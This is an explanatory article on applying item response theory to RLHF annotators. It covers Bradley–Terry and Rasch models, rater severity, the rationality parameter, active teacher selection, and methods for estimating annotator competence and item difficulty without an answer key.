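# Modeling human feedback givers as test takers with domain-specific abilities

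## Preference comparisons and the theory of tests

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. It comes from psychometrics, the science of testing, and analysts use it for large school assessments such as PISA. Researchers have begun to apply it to annotators, who judge the outputs of AI systems, usually by choosing the better of two responses. Developers train AI models on those choices. An annotator who can tell sound code from broken code may be a poor judge of tax advice, yet most training methods give that annotator's choices the same weight in both domains. If annotators resemble test takers and comparisons resemble test questions, researchers might be able to use IRT to estimate which domains each annotator judges reliably.

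### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices for training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

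At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general language model and called the result InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained a language model to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number.
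3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model until its responses earned higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, places it beside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers. Human preferences still matter most for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style, where no automatic checker can correct a bad judge's errors.

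The second step rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2)

Here P is a probability, r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

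The formula has no term for the person who answered. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes the same point about the standard training objective, which drops the annotator's index when it pools the data. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error only by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, the same for every contractor and every pair of clips.

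Suppose a physician and three laypeople compare two medical answers. The physician prefers the correct one, and the laypeople all prefer the other, which is more fluent but wrong. The four votes count equally, so a reward model free to fit this one pair would give the wrong answer a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the correct answer's. The fitted difference would be the same if the dissenter were a layperson instead of the physician.

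Disagreement is common in real data. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish differences of taste from carelessness or lack of knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with expertise mostly through instructions, generally telling contractors to skip comparisons they lacked the knowledge to judge. This works only to the extent that contractors recognize the gaps in their knowledge.

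*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the RLHF pipeline as a measurement procedure with three unstated premises, namely that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. How well these premises hold varies with the task, the content and the annotator, and the paper argues that the field has no tools for assessing this for a given answer. Testing organisations have worked on a related problem for decades.

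### The logistic models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, contrast IRT with the older practice of adding up correct answers. A total score is a fair measure when everyone answers the same questions, but when people receive different ones, those with easier questions look more able. Annotators nearly always receive different questions. IRT addresses this problem by modelling each answer, with separate parameters for the person and the question.

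The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(annotator j answers item i correctly) = σ(θ_j − b_i)

An item is a test question, which in preference data is a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The ability of annotator j is θ_j, and the difficulty of item i is b_i. Both are on the same scale, measured in logits (the logarithm of the odds).

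An annotator with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, because ability minus difficulty is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73. On an item of difficulty 2, the difference is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. A colleague with ability 0 has chances of 50% and 12% on the same two items. The first annotator's odds are 2.7 to 1 on the easy item and 0.37 to 1 on the hard one, while the colleague's are 1 to 1 and 0.14 to 1. On both items, the first annotator's odds are 2.7 times the colleague's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, derives the general result that difficulty cancels out of this ratio, so two people can be compared even if they answered different items. This holds only where the Rasch model fits the data.

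In 1968 Allan Birnbaum introduced two extensions. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a_i, a positive number for how sharply the chance of success on item i rises with ability:

P = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

With a discrimination of 2, the annotator of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly on the item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on the item of difficulty 2. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and the answer gives much less information about the annotator. A comparison between two nearly equal responses might have low discrimination.

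The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c_i, a floor under the chance of success:

P = c_i + (1 − c_i) σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

A test taker who knows nothing still gets a four-option multiple-choice question right about a quarter of the time, so c_i is near 0.25. A comparison has two options, which suggests a c_i of 0.5. With that value and a discrimination of 1, the annotator of ability 1 has an 87% and a 63% chance of answering the two items correctly.

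The gap between 63% and 27% on the harder item is substantive. An annotator who has no idea which of two responses is better can guess and be right half the time. An annotator who is right only 27% of the time must be drawn towards the worse response, as might happen when a false answer is longer and more confidently worded than the true one. The Rasch model allows for accuracy below 50%, whereas a three-parameter model with a floor of 0.5 rules it out by assumption.

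All three models also assume local independence, meaning that once ability and item properties are known, a person's answer to one item gives no further information about their answer to another. The InstructGPT data fit this assumption poorly. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons from one sitting with one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found these comparisons so correlated that shuffling them into a single dataset made the reward model overfit in one pass. Counting them as 36 separate test answers would overstate how much they reveal about the annotator.

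The formulas σ(θ_j − b_i) and σ(r1 − r2) are similar because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, Bradley–Terry is the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the item's difficulty. In a reward model, both competitors are AI responses. A response therefore takes the place of the test taker, and the formula has no term for the person who judged the responses.

### The response matrix

Psychometricians lay out test data as a matrix with one row per person and one column per item. For preference data the rows are annotators and the columns are comparisons. An invented example, in which 1 and 2 stand for the response chosen and a dash for a comparison the annotator never saw:

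| | Code, pair A | Code, pair B | Medicine, pair C | Medicine, pair D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |

In a school exam, the cells would hold marks, because the examiner has an answer key. Preference data usually has no answer key, so the cells hold choices, and turning those choices into marks requires additional information or an additional assumption.

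Real matrices also have far more dashes than this one. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons were labelled by a single contractor each, to save money. With about 40 contractors, a column with a single entry is 2.5% full. If that entry is a mistake, the column alone doesn't show whether the comparison was hard or the contractor was weak in that subject. This matters a great deal for judging the annotators, but less for training a reward model, because the network learns patterns across thousands of prompts.

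Reconstructing the rows requires a stable identifier for each annotator, which some datasets lack. Raj uses PRISM, a public preference dataset that has them. The part used to train and test Raj's reward model contains 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 participants, or about 19 pairs per person.

### Who takes the test?

The matrix does not dictate who plays the test taker, and researchers have cast the parts in two ways.

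*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) treats annotators as test takers. Its data come from crowdsourced labelling, where many people assign examples to categories. Each annotator has an ability and each labelling task has a difficulty, and the procedure estimates both along with the correct labels, which are unknown. It produces a number for each annotator that describes how likely that person is to be right. A preference comparison is also a labelling task, with "response 1 is better" and "response 2 is better" as the two categories.

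Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give the role to the AI output. The summary or answer under review is like a student's essay, and the annotator is like the examiner who marks it. They use the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model from right-or-wrong answers to scores on a scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

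The left side is the log-odds that an output receives score k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ_n is the quality of output n, δ_i is the difficulty of criterion i (such as accuracy or coherence), and ρ_j is the severity of rater j, the tendency to score work of the same quality lower than other raters do. τ_jk is rater j's threshold between scores k − 1 and k, which captures habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

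Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored machine-written and human-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. By the model's estimates, three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. Adjusting for this changed the ranking of the summarising systems. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to hate speech. It treats online comments as the test takers and places comments, survey questions and raters on one logit scale.

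The same annotator therefore ends up with numbers of quite different meaning:

| | Annotator as test taker | AI output as test taker |
|---|---|---|
| Ability θ belongs to | the annotator | the output |
| What counts against success | difficulty of the comparison | a demanding criterion and a severe rater |
| Usual data | a choice between two responses | a score on a scale |
| What the annotator's number describes | chance of choosing the better response | tendency to score low |
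| Example | Wullschleger and colleagues | Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish |

When analysts treat the AI output as the test taker, the annotator is a source of distortion that they try to remove. This is useful for ranking AI systems, but an annotator's severity is a poor guide to competence, since a harsh examiner may still put every essay in the right order. Analysts get a separate measure of competence only when they treat the annotator as the test taker.

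Treating annotators as test takers can show who is competent at what only if one response in each comparison really is better and an analyst can find out which without an answer key. It also requires models with several abilities per person, and the three logistic models allow only one. With one ability per person, an annotator who is more likely than a colleague to be right on one comparison is more likely to be right on every comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the counterexample of an AI system that beats a rival on mathematics but trails it on coding, and people differ in the same way. Each extra ability is one more unknown to estimate for every annotator, and the PRISM data has about 19 choices per annotator from which to estimate it.

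## Severity, consistency and competence are different properties of a rater

A low score can mean that the response is poor, but it can also come from a rater who has high standards, is erratic, or can't tell good work from bad. Researchers who study examiners treat severity, consistency and competence as separate properties. Severity is the tendency to score low. Consistency is the tendency to judge the same work the same way each time. Competence is the chance of recognising which of two responses is better, and it corresponds to the ability θ_j in the logistic models.

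Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) estimate severity and consistency separately for each examiner. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes a parameter for an examiner's ability to detect the true category of a piece of work, which is closer to competence.

Three invented raters show how these properties can vary separately. Each scores the same four responses from 1 to 7 on two different days, and an answer key gives the true quality of each response. Hana has high standards and judges well. Emil's scores change from day to day. Stella rewards length, and in this set the two weakest responses are the longest.

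| Response | True quality | Hana (day 1, day 2) | Emil (day 1, day 2) | Stella (day 1, day 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 4 | 4, 4 |
| B | 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 6 | 3, 3 |
| C | 4 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 | 6, 6 |
| D | 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Hana is the only severe rater, scoring two points too low, and Emil is the only inconsistent one. Stella's average is exactly right and her scores never change, yet she orders fewer pairs correctly than random guessing would. A project manager who checked only the average distance from the true score would be misled, because Emil misses by 1.25 points, while Hana, the best judge of the three, and Stella, the worst, both miss by 2.

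### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, is the usual tool for estimating severity. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, it reads:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

Suppose a rater is choosing between a 5 and a 6 for a summary's coherence. The summary's quality θ_n is 2 logits, the difficulty δ_i of the coherence criterion is 0.5, the rater's threshold τ_jk between the two scores is 0.5, and the rater's severity ρ_j is 0, which is average. Subtracting the other three values from the quality gives log-odds of 1, so a 6 is 2.7 times as likely as a 5. If the rater's severity were 1, the log-odds would be 0 and the two scores would be equally likely. At a severity of 2, the log-odds would be −1 and a 6 would be only 0.37 times as likely as a 5. One extra logit of severity has the same effect on a score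 as one logit less of quality, so an analyst can't separate the two from a single score and needs raters whose assignments overlap.

The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. If two neighbouring thresholds lie far apart, the score between them covers a wide range of quality and the rater gives it often. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore treat widely spread thresholds as a sign of centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale.

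The many-facet Rasch model adds its effects together and gives each rater a fixed severity. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which documents a program for fitting the model, describes the rater as an independent expert and not a "scoring machine". Experts can therefore have different standards, but the model can only estimate their severity relative to each other, so it can't detect harshness that the whole pool shares. Adding one logit to every rater's severity and one to every output's quality leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a zero point. Uto and Ueno's *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* sets the first rater's severity to zero.

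### What adjusting for severity did to a ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed data from an early OpenAI project on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 systems, counting human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The four rating scales were content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

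At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because of how the raters used the scale. Two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but so many scores were 7s that much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, and kappa discounts it.

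Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the systems in three ways. On raw averages, the best of the trained models was T5, which has 11 billion parameters. A model trained on human-written summaries from the same news source came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. A partial credit model, which has item thresholds but no rater terms, moved the human-feedback model up to second. The many-facet model changed the order more, placing two human-feedback models above every other system, including the human writers. They attribute this to severe raters having scored one of the two models, including Rater 10, who also kept to the middle of the scale.

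This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change which system looks best, but weaker evidence for the new ranking itself. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system's summaries separately. They also tried adding the summarising system as a term in the model, which would have put all 19 systems on one scale, but they could not estimate this version because the data did not single out one set of parameter values (an identification problem). The adjusted ranking therefore compares averages from separate fits, which is sound only if zero means the same thing in each fit. They call the results a proof of concept.

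The reanalysis also leaves open which raters judged well. Most raters' scores clustered at 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have deserved these scores, or that the raters may have been unable to tell the score levels apart. Raters 4, 10 and 12, the three whom the model identifies as mostly severe, did not show this clustering. They may be generally harsh, or they may have noticed flaws that the others missed. We can't tell which from the severity estimates, because they measure only how far a rater's scores fall below those of other raters.

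### Severity cancels when one rater compares two responses

Reward models usually learn from choices, and for choices a constant severity makes no difference. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, sets out the reason, following a 1978 result by David Andrich. Write S_A and S_B for the quality of two pieces of work, F for the judge's severity, and e_A and e_B for random error. The judge's impressions are:

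impression of A = S_A − F + e_A

impression of B = S_B − F + e_B

The judge picks whichever impression is higher, so only the difference matters:

difference = S_A − S_B + e_A − e_B

The severity term F cancels out when a rater compares two responses, because it shifts both scores equally. For example, Hana gives response A a 4 and response B a 3, where the answer key has 6 and 5. Both of her scores are two points lower than the key's, but she still prefers A.

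British exam boards adopted paired comparisons partly for this reason. They wanted to know whether grades from different boards were equivalent. In an older method, examiners judged whether a script from a rival board was above or below their own mental standard, which worked only if those standards matched. With paired comparisons, examiners judge which of two scripts is better, so they don't need a common standard.

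Comparative judgement still requires common criteria, because, as Bramley adds, the judges must have the same underlying trait in mind. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) likewise argue that comparison removes the effect of individual leniency, provided that judges can perceive differences in quality using shared criteria. In their study, *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, 23 teachers and examiners compared pairs drawn from 564 geography essays, and the resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97. High reliability means that repeating the exercise would produce much the same order, which would also be true if every judge ranked the essays by length.

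*Rating the Raters* shows that agreement among raters does not prove that a rating scale works. Nine language models rated social media comments for violent content and agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was .758, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the thresholds between their answer categories were out of order, so a stronger answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison only under three conditions. First, the same rater must judge both responses. Suppose Hana gives response B a 3 when its true quality is 5, while an accurate colleague with average standards gives response C the 4 it deserves. Converting these scores into a preference would wrongly record that C beat B. Second, the rater's severity must be the same for both responses. If it varies with content, it can still affect the difference between the scores. Third,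 the scale must have enough room to show which response is better. A very harsh rater may give two bad responses a 1 each, although the rater could easily have said which was worse.

The severity problem in the summarisation data therefore mainly affects evaluation by scores. It gives little reason to distrust a reward model trained on each annotator's direct choices. Correcting for severity would not improve such a model, but differences in consistency and competence remain a concern.

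### Consistency and the rationality parameter

A rater's impressions can differ from quality by a multiplier as well as by a constant. Suppose that a rater's impression of a response is β(S − F) + e. Subtracting one impression from the other removes F as before, but it leaves β(S_A − S_B), so the multiplier stays. With rewards in place of quality, and a suitable distribution for the errors, this gives the Bradley–Terry model with one extra parameter:

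P(response 1 preferred) = σ(β(r1 − r2))

Researchers call β the rationality parameter. The annotator almost always picks the response with the higher reward when β is large, and picks at random when it is 0.

| β | Chance of picking the better response, reward lead of 1 | Reward lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The standard reward model in effect sets β to 1 for everyone. Uto and Ueno point out that the common form of the many-facet Rasch model is similarly restricted, since it gives raters different severities but the same consistency. They describe an alternative that also gives each rater a consistency parameter, which multiplies the whole expression much as β does here.

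Suppose the reward is the true quality in the table of four responses, and each rater's choices follow the scores. We can then fit β to each rater's twelve choices. The estimate for Emil is about 0.2. Hana never contradicts the answer key, so the estimate for her grows without limit.

This parameter doesn't quite measure consistency in the everyday sense. Uto and Ueno define consistency as the extent to which a rater gives similar ratings to work of similar quality. Stella always gives the same response the same score, but she would give very different scores to a short and a long response of equal quality. She is therefore inconsistent by that definition, and an estimate based on quality could put her close to Emil, although his errors come from noise and hers from a rule.

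### Using β to decide whom to ask

If annotators differ in β, a developer can choose between them. The obvious policy is to ask the most rational annotator available. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that this is often not the best one. ("Teacher" is their word for an annotator.)

Their learner starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws a random pair of items and calculates how much an answer from each teacher would be expected to reduce the error in its beliefs. It asks the teacher with the largest expected reduction, updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and repeats the process with another pair.

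A noisier teacher can be more useful because how often they make mistakes depends on the size of the difference between two responses. If response A leads response B by 0.5 points, a teacher with a β of 50 picks A practically every time, and does the same if A leads by 3, so their answers show only which response is better. A teacher with a β of 1 picks A 62% of the time when it leads by 0.5 and 95% of the time when it leads by 3, so after enough answers the learner can tell a narrow lead from a wide one. A reward model needs this information because its training depends on how much better a response is, not just on whether it is better.

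Barnett and colleagues tested the method in a simulation about recommending restaurants. Each restaurant had three features (cleanliness, spiciness and whether it catered for vegans), and the learner had to work out how much weight to give each one. It could choose from 21 simulated teachers, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. Choosing teachers by expected information gave more accurate weights than always asking the most rational teacher, choosing at random or always using a β of 1. The learner tended to start with highly rational teachers, whose answers established the direction of each preference, and to move to noisier ones once only the strength of the preferences was uncertain.

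Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, extended the problem to include costs and timing. In their Hidden Utility Bandit, an agent can either take an action that produces an item, whose value it isn't shown, or pay a teacher to compare two items. Each question takes time the agent could have used to obtain an item. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, searches several steps ahead to decide when to ask and whom, whereas the method of Barnett and colleagues looks only one question ahead.

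Their main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. The student values application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1, and the system has to learn this from three professors with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. One conference offers mostly application papers and another mostly benchmark papers. The first is the better recommendation if application papers are worth 8, but the second is better if they are worth 6. Professor 3, who is almost never wrong, will say in both cases that application papers are preferable. Freedman and colleagues conclude that asking the noisy Professor 2 is sometimes more informative.

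The principle holds, but with these numbers Professor 2 is a very slow source of information. With a β of 0.01, the professor prefers the application paper 50.75% of the time when it leads by 3 points and 50.25% when it leads by 1. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 answers, and the experiments ran for 1,000 steps. A useful noisy teacher needs a β that makes error rates visibly different for small and large leads.

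Across 20 such tasks, with 25 runs of each, Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average discounted reward and learned the most accurate values. The rival methods gathered answers for a fixed period and then stopped learning, as most RLHF projects do, but they were at a disadvantage because they estimated values from Professor 2's answers. In a more informative comparison, the same algorithm with randomly assigned teachers typically failed to identify the best conference. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which three kinds of COVID-19 test, with different accuracies and prices, served as the teachers. The algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at random without testing earned slightly more reward but never revealed which vaccine worked best.

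Both lines of work need a value for β. Barnett and colleagues assume that it is known and constant for each teacher. They suggest letting it vary to capture specialisation, and Liu and colleagues also object that one value per annotator cannot describe someone who is reliable on some types of prompt and unreliable on others. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β by having every teacher compare the same two items. If one teacher picks the better item 95% of the time and another 73%, the log-odds are about 3 and 1, so the first teacher's β is about three times the second's. Because the size of the gap between the items is unknown, the method recovers β only up to a common scale. It also requires knowing which item is better.

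### Raters who are reliably wrong

Researchers differ on which values β can take. Barnett and colleagues prove convergence for positive values, Freedman and colleagues allow zero and above, and Liu and colleagues allow any real number. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a comparable parameter that runs from 0 to 1.

If β cannot be negative, the formula gives every annotator at least a 50% chance of picking the better response in every pair, but Stella was right in only 4 of her 12. Her best-fitting β is about −0.74. Under the restriction it becomes 0, the value for someone who chooses at random, so the learner would ignore her. That does less damage than trusting her, but it throws away evidence and wrongly implies that her choices are random. An annotator who picks the better of two responses 10% of the time is as informative as one who does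 so 90% of the time, provided we know which is which. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type fail to account for systematic biases in human judgement.

The formula is easily changed to let β go below zero. With a β of −1, an annotator picks the better response 27% of the time when its lead is 1 point and 5% when the lead is 3. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models with a signed parameter of this kind, including GLAD, a 2009 model in which positive expertise means a reliable worker, zero an uninformative one and negative an adversarial one. Another earlier model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the preference that fits the common ranking rather than the reverse. The analyst should reverse the answers of an annotator whose q is near 0.

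Reversing a rater's answers works better for a saboteur, who deliberately picks the worse response, than for Stella, who tends to pick the longer one. Reversing her choices would make 8 of the 12 correct, but only because the weak responses in this set happen to be long. In a set where the better response is usually the longer one, her original choices would be mostly right, and reversing them would make them mostly wrong. A negative number shows that she was wrong but doesn't show the reason.

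A deeper problem with β, signed or not, is that it measures how closely an annotator's choices follow r1 − r2, and in practice the rewards come from the annotators' own choices. If most annotators share an error, the fitted reward will contain it. In a pool of three Stellas and one Hana, the reward would tend to favour long responses, the Stellas would look rational, and Hana would look erratic or adversarial. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves each product β(r1 − r2) unchanged, so the choices fit both accounts equally well. We can tell from the choices that there are two camps, but we need outside evidence or an assumption, such as that most annotators are competent, to decide which is right. Exam boards have the same problem with judges who "misfit", meaning that they often prefer the script that the other judges rank lower. Bramley interprets misfit as a sign that the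 judge has a different conception of what makes a script good, not as proof of a mistake.

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system relying on biased estimates might stop asking some groups of people. Their model assumes that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. If teachers want different things, a low β may reflect a minority opinion rather than poor judgment.

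One reply is that the outside evidence is often easy to get. A project can mix in some gold-standard comparisons, for which experts have already established the better response, and check each annotator against them. This works well for detecting an annotator like Stella. If she gets only 4 of 20 gold comparisons right, the result distinguishes her from a careless annotator as well as from a good one, because someone who guessed would do that badly only about 0.6% of the time. The estimation method of Freedman and colleagues would also detect her if it allowed β to be negative. They assume that β is at least zero, but their formula takes the log-odds of picking the item known to be better, which are negative for anyone who picks it less than half the time.

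The reply is sound, and it means that requiring β to be non-negative is a choice, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the results. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* treats its parameter as the annotator's commitment, from 0 for someone who labels at random to 1 for someone fully committed. No value of this parameter describes an annotator who tries hard and is wrong. A manager who used this model might offer Stella more money when she needs training or different work.

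The check also detects only the kinds of error that the gold comparisons can trigger. Stella gets full marks if the better response is the longer one in all 20 comparisons. If all 20 are about code, a perfect score is weak evidence of how well she judges medical advice.

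## Estimating ability and difficulty without an answer key

Gold comparisons take up experts' time, so most of a project's data will have no established answer. Agreement between people can partly replace the missing answers as evidence of ability, because people who know the right answer agree with each other, while people who guess agree with anyone only by chance.

Researchers in two other fields worked this out long before RLHF. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody has the patient's true response. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) addresses a version of the problem in anthropology. An ethnographer who questions people about their culture knows neither the right answers nor how much each person knows, and the paper's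 method estimates both together.

### Inferring competence from agreement

Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, set out the theory for yes-or-no questions. They make three assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone.
- Given the correct answer, one person's reply gives no information about another's.
- Every question is equally difficult.

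In the simplest version, person j knows the answer with probability D_j and otherwise guesses. D_j is the person's competence. Someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time, 80% through knowledge and 10% through lucky guesses. Two people always agree when both know the answer, and agree half the time when at least one is guessing, so:

P(i and j agree) = (1 + D_i D_j) / 2

An analyst can count how often two annotators agree. Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, which correspond to competences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. An analyst can recover the competences from these three rates alone. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products of the competences: 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives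 0.64, the square of the first annotator's competence, which is therefore 0.8. Two annotators would not be enough, because the analyst would have one product and two unknowns.

With more people, there are more pairs than unknowns, so Batchelder and Romney look for the competences that best fit all the pairs. In simulations with ten people and 50 questions, the average estimates were within 0.02 of the true values, and the estimates varied only slightly more than estimates made with the answer key. They also tried the method on 41 students' answers to a 40-question true-or-false test of general knowledge. It reconstructed the answer key accurately, and its competence estimates correlated highly with those based on the real key.

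### A minority can outweigh a majority

Once we have the competences, we can infer the answers from them. Batchelder and Romney show that the most probable answer is the one that wins a vote in which each person's weight is their log-odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the person's accuracy.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If one annotator of the first kind prefers response 1 and two of the second kind prefer response 2, response 1 wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The gap of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so response 1 is better with a probability of 80%. A majority vote among these three people would be right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always follows the first annotator, so it is right 90% of the time. A physician with 90% accuracy would also outweigh three laypeople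 with 60% accuracy, by 2.20 to 1.22.

The method needs several people per question, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler. Batchelder and Romney calculated that a researcher needs 17 informants to settle 95% of the questions with 95% confidence if the informants are right 75% of the time, and six if they are right 90% of the time.

### Estimating labels, abilities and difficulties in turn

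Dawid and Skene's model lets an annotator's accuracy depend on the right answer. Each annotator has a table of error rates, with a row for each true category. For a preference comparison, the categories are "response 1 is better" and "response 2 is better", and an annotator who favours whichever response comes first will have different error rates in the two rows. The model still has no term for difficulty.

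Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added one. In their model, GLAD, the chance that annotator j is right about item i is:

P = σ(θ_j s_i)

Here θ_j is ability, and s_i is a positive number that is large for easy items. Its inverse, 1/s_i, is the difficulty. The abilities, the difficulties and the correct labels are all unknown, so the procedure estimates them in turn:

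1. Guess the labels. If everyone starts with the same positive ability and every item with the same difficulty, the first guess is a majority vote. The guess is a probability, which is closer to certainty when the majority is larger.
2. Estimate abilities and difficulties, using the guessed labels as a provisional answer key. Annotators who mostly match it get higher abilities. Items on which able annotators match it get lower difficulties.
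3. Estimate the labels again with a weighted vote, in which annotator j's weight on item i is now θ_j s_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose an annotator loses a vote two to one, so the provisional key marks her as wrong. Across the rest of the data, she matches the key 90% of the time, while the other two annotators each match it 60% of the time. On an item of average difficulty, step 3 gives an 80% probability that she was right. The new label raises her estimated ability a little in the next round and lowers theirs.

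This alternation is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene had also used. EM can settle on a poor solution if its starting values are bad, but Whitehill and colleagues found that they made little difference. Over 50 runs from random positive starting values, the share of correct labels had a standard deviation of 0.024 percentage points.

The GLAD paper tested the value of the difficulty term in a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images. All labellers were right about the easy half of the images. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, the Dawid–Skene method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority vote would almost never be wrong with such a group, so the ratio was presumably the reverse. If so, the simulation shows how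 well GLAD works when about two of the 50 labellers are experts and the rest are close to guessing on the hard images.

The gain on real data was smaller. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs involved the muscles around the eyes, a judgment that even certified experts find hard. GLAD's labels matched those of two experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for majority vote. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 64%.

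### Three reasons why a comparison is hard

A single difficulty parameter covers several situations. First, the two responses may be almost equally good. Experts and laypeople will then both be close to 50% accuracy, and a mistake matters little. Second, the comparison may require specialist knowledge, such as whether a drug dose is safe. Experts stay accurate while others guess or, if the wrong answer looks plausible, do worse than guessing. Third, the question may be unclear. If a user asks for a "short" summary and one response has 50 words while the other has 200, annotators may disagree because they understand the request differently, and more expertise will not resolve the disagreement.

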